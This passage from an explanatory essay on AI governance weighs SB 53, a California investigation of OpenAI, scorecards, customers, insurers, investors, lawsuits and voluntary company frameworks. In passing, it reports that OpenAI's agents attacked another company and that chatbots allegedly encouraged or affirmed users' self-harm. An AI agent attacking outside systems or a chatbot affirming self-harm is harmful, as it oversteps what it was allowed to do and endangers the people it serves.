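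In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). The attorney general opened a formal investigation into the incident that month, and his office served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). A subpoena can force a company to hand over internal records, which no scorecard or voluntary auditor can do.

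### Scorecards, customers, insurers, investors and lawsuits

Public scorecards give companies a reason to publish more, as the Transparency Index did when it asked them directly for information. There is less evidence that scorecards improve safety. Of the eight companies that the Future of Life Institute graded in both its winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, only Meta's overall grade rose, while four fell and three stayed the same. Changes to the panel and indicators also affected the grades. Grades might have fallen further without the publicity, but there is no comparison group to test this because all nine graded companies faced the same scrutiny.

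Large customers can demand better safety or fewer restrictions, so their effect on standards depends on what they want as well as how much they spend. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed earlier bans on military use of their models. The Pentagon then punished Anthropic for keeping two of its remaining limits. A hospital or bank is more likely to push for safety, because it would be responsible for harm to its patients or borrowers.

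Insurers could reward careful companies with lower premiums. Suppose a developer has a 2% yearly chance of facing a $100 million claim, and better testing would cut this to 1%. The expected yearly cost would fall from $2 million to $1 million. If the premium fell by the same amount, the developer could spend $600,000 on the tests and still save money. But if insurers can't tell which developers test well, they have to charge careful and careless ones the same. They also have few past AI losses from which to calculate the odds. Insurance can help more with ordinary harms than with catastrophes, which insurers may be unable to cover.

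Pressure from investors probably does more to make AI companies disclose information than to make them show restraint. Investors have a stronger legal claim to the truth than the public does. Anthropic disclosed in a share prospectus that it had met its threshold for automated research, and shareholders can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus. But investors may lose money when a company delays a model, and in 2023 they helped force OpenAI's board to take Altman back.

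Lawsuits can impose much larger costs than SB 53, especially when a product has millions of users. Families have brought a growing number of wrongful-death cases against OpenAI, Google and others over chatbots that allegedly encouraged or affirmed self-harm. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, seeking damages and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). If a court found 100,000 violations, the penalties alone could reach $1 billion.

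There is some evidence that such cases change products. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, about a month after the parents of a 16-year-old, Adam Raine, sued the company over his death. OpenAI may have planned the controls anyway, and US regulators were also starting to ask about chatbots and children. But lawsuits come after the harm, and they work best when a victim can show which product caused it. They do much less to prevent a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer.

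### The case for letting companies write the rules first

Companies can write rules faster than legislatures. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, more than two years before SB 53 took effect. Companies can also correct mistakes sooner. For example, a law that relied on quick tests of biological knowledge would have gone out of date once models could pass them. Developers' staff also know things about unreleased models that no legislator does.

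The best evidence for self-governance is that lawmakers have used its results. Williams and Freund write that companies' voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules. Without these frameworks, legislators would have had to invent thresholds and reporting duties for a technology they had little experience regulating.

However, laws based on companies' own rules can share the weaknesses of those rules. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 basically requires a company to adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. Such a law makes companies' promises more reliable but lets them decide how much to promise.

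Voluntary rules can also delay legislation by making it seem unnecessary. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite research by Givel, who used previously confidential documents from the chemical industry's trade association to argue that Responsible Care was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. The evidence from AI is less direct. OpenAI had its own safety framework when it opposed SB 53, and it asked for a stronger law only after its agents had attacked another company. That doesn't show that OpenAI adopted the framework insincerely or that the framework delayed the law, and a company can have good reasons to oppose a badly written bill.

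Outsiders can better judge a company's motives by comparing its promises with its lobbying. A developer that already publishes its test results would lose little from a law requiring every competitor to do the same, and would no longer have to worry about rivals saving money by skipping the work. If it opposes such a law, it should be able to name the clause it objects to and propose a better one.
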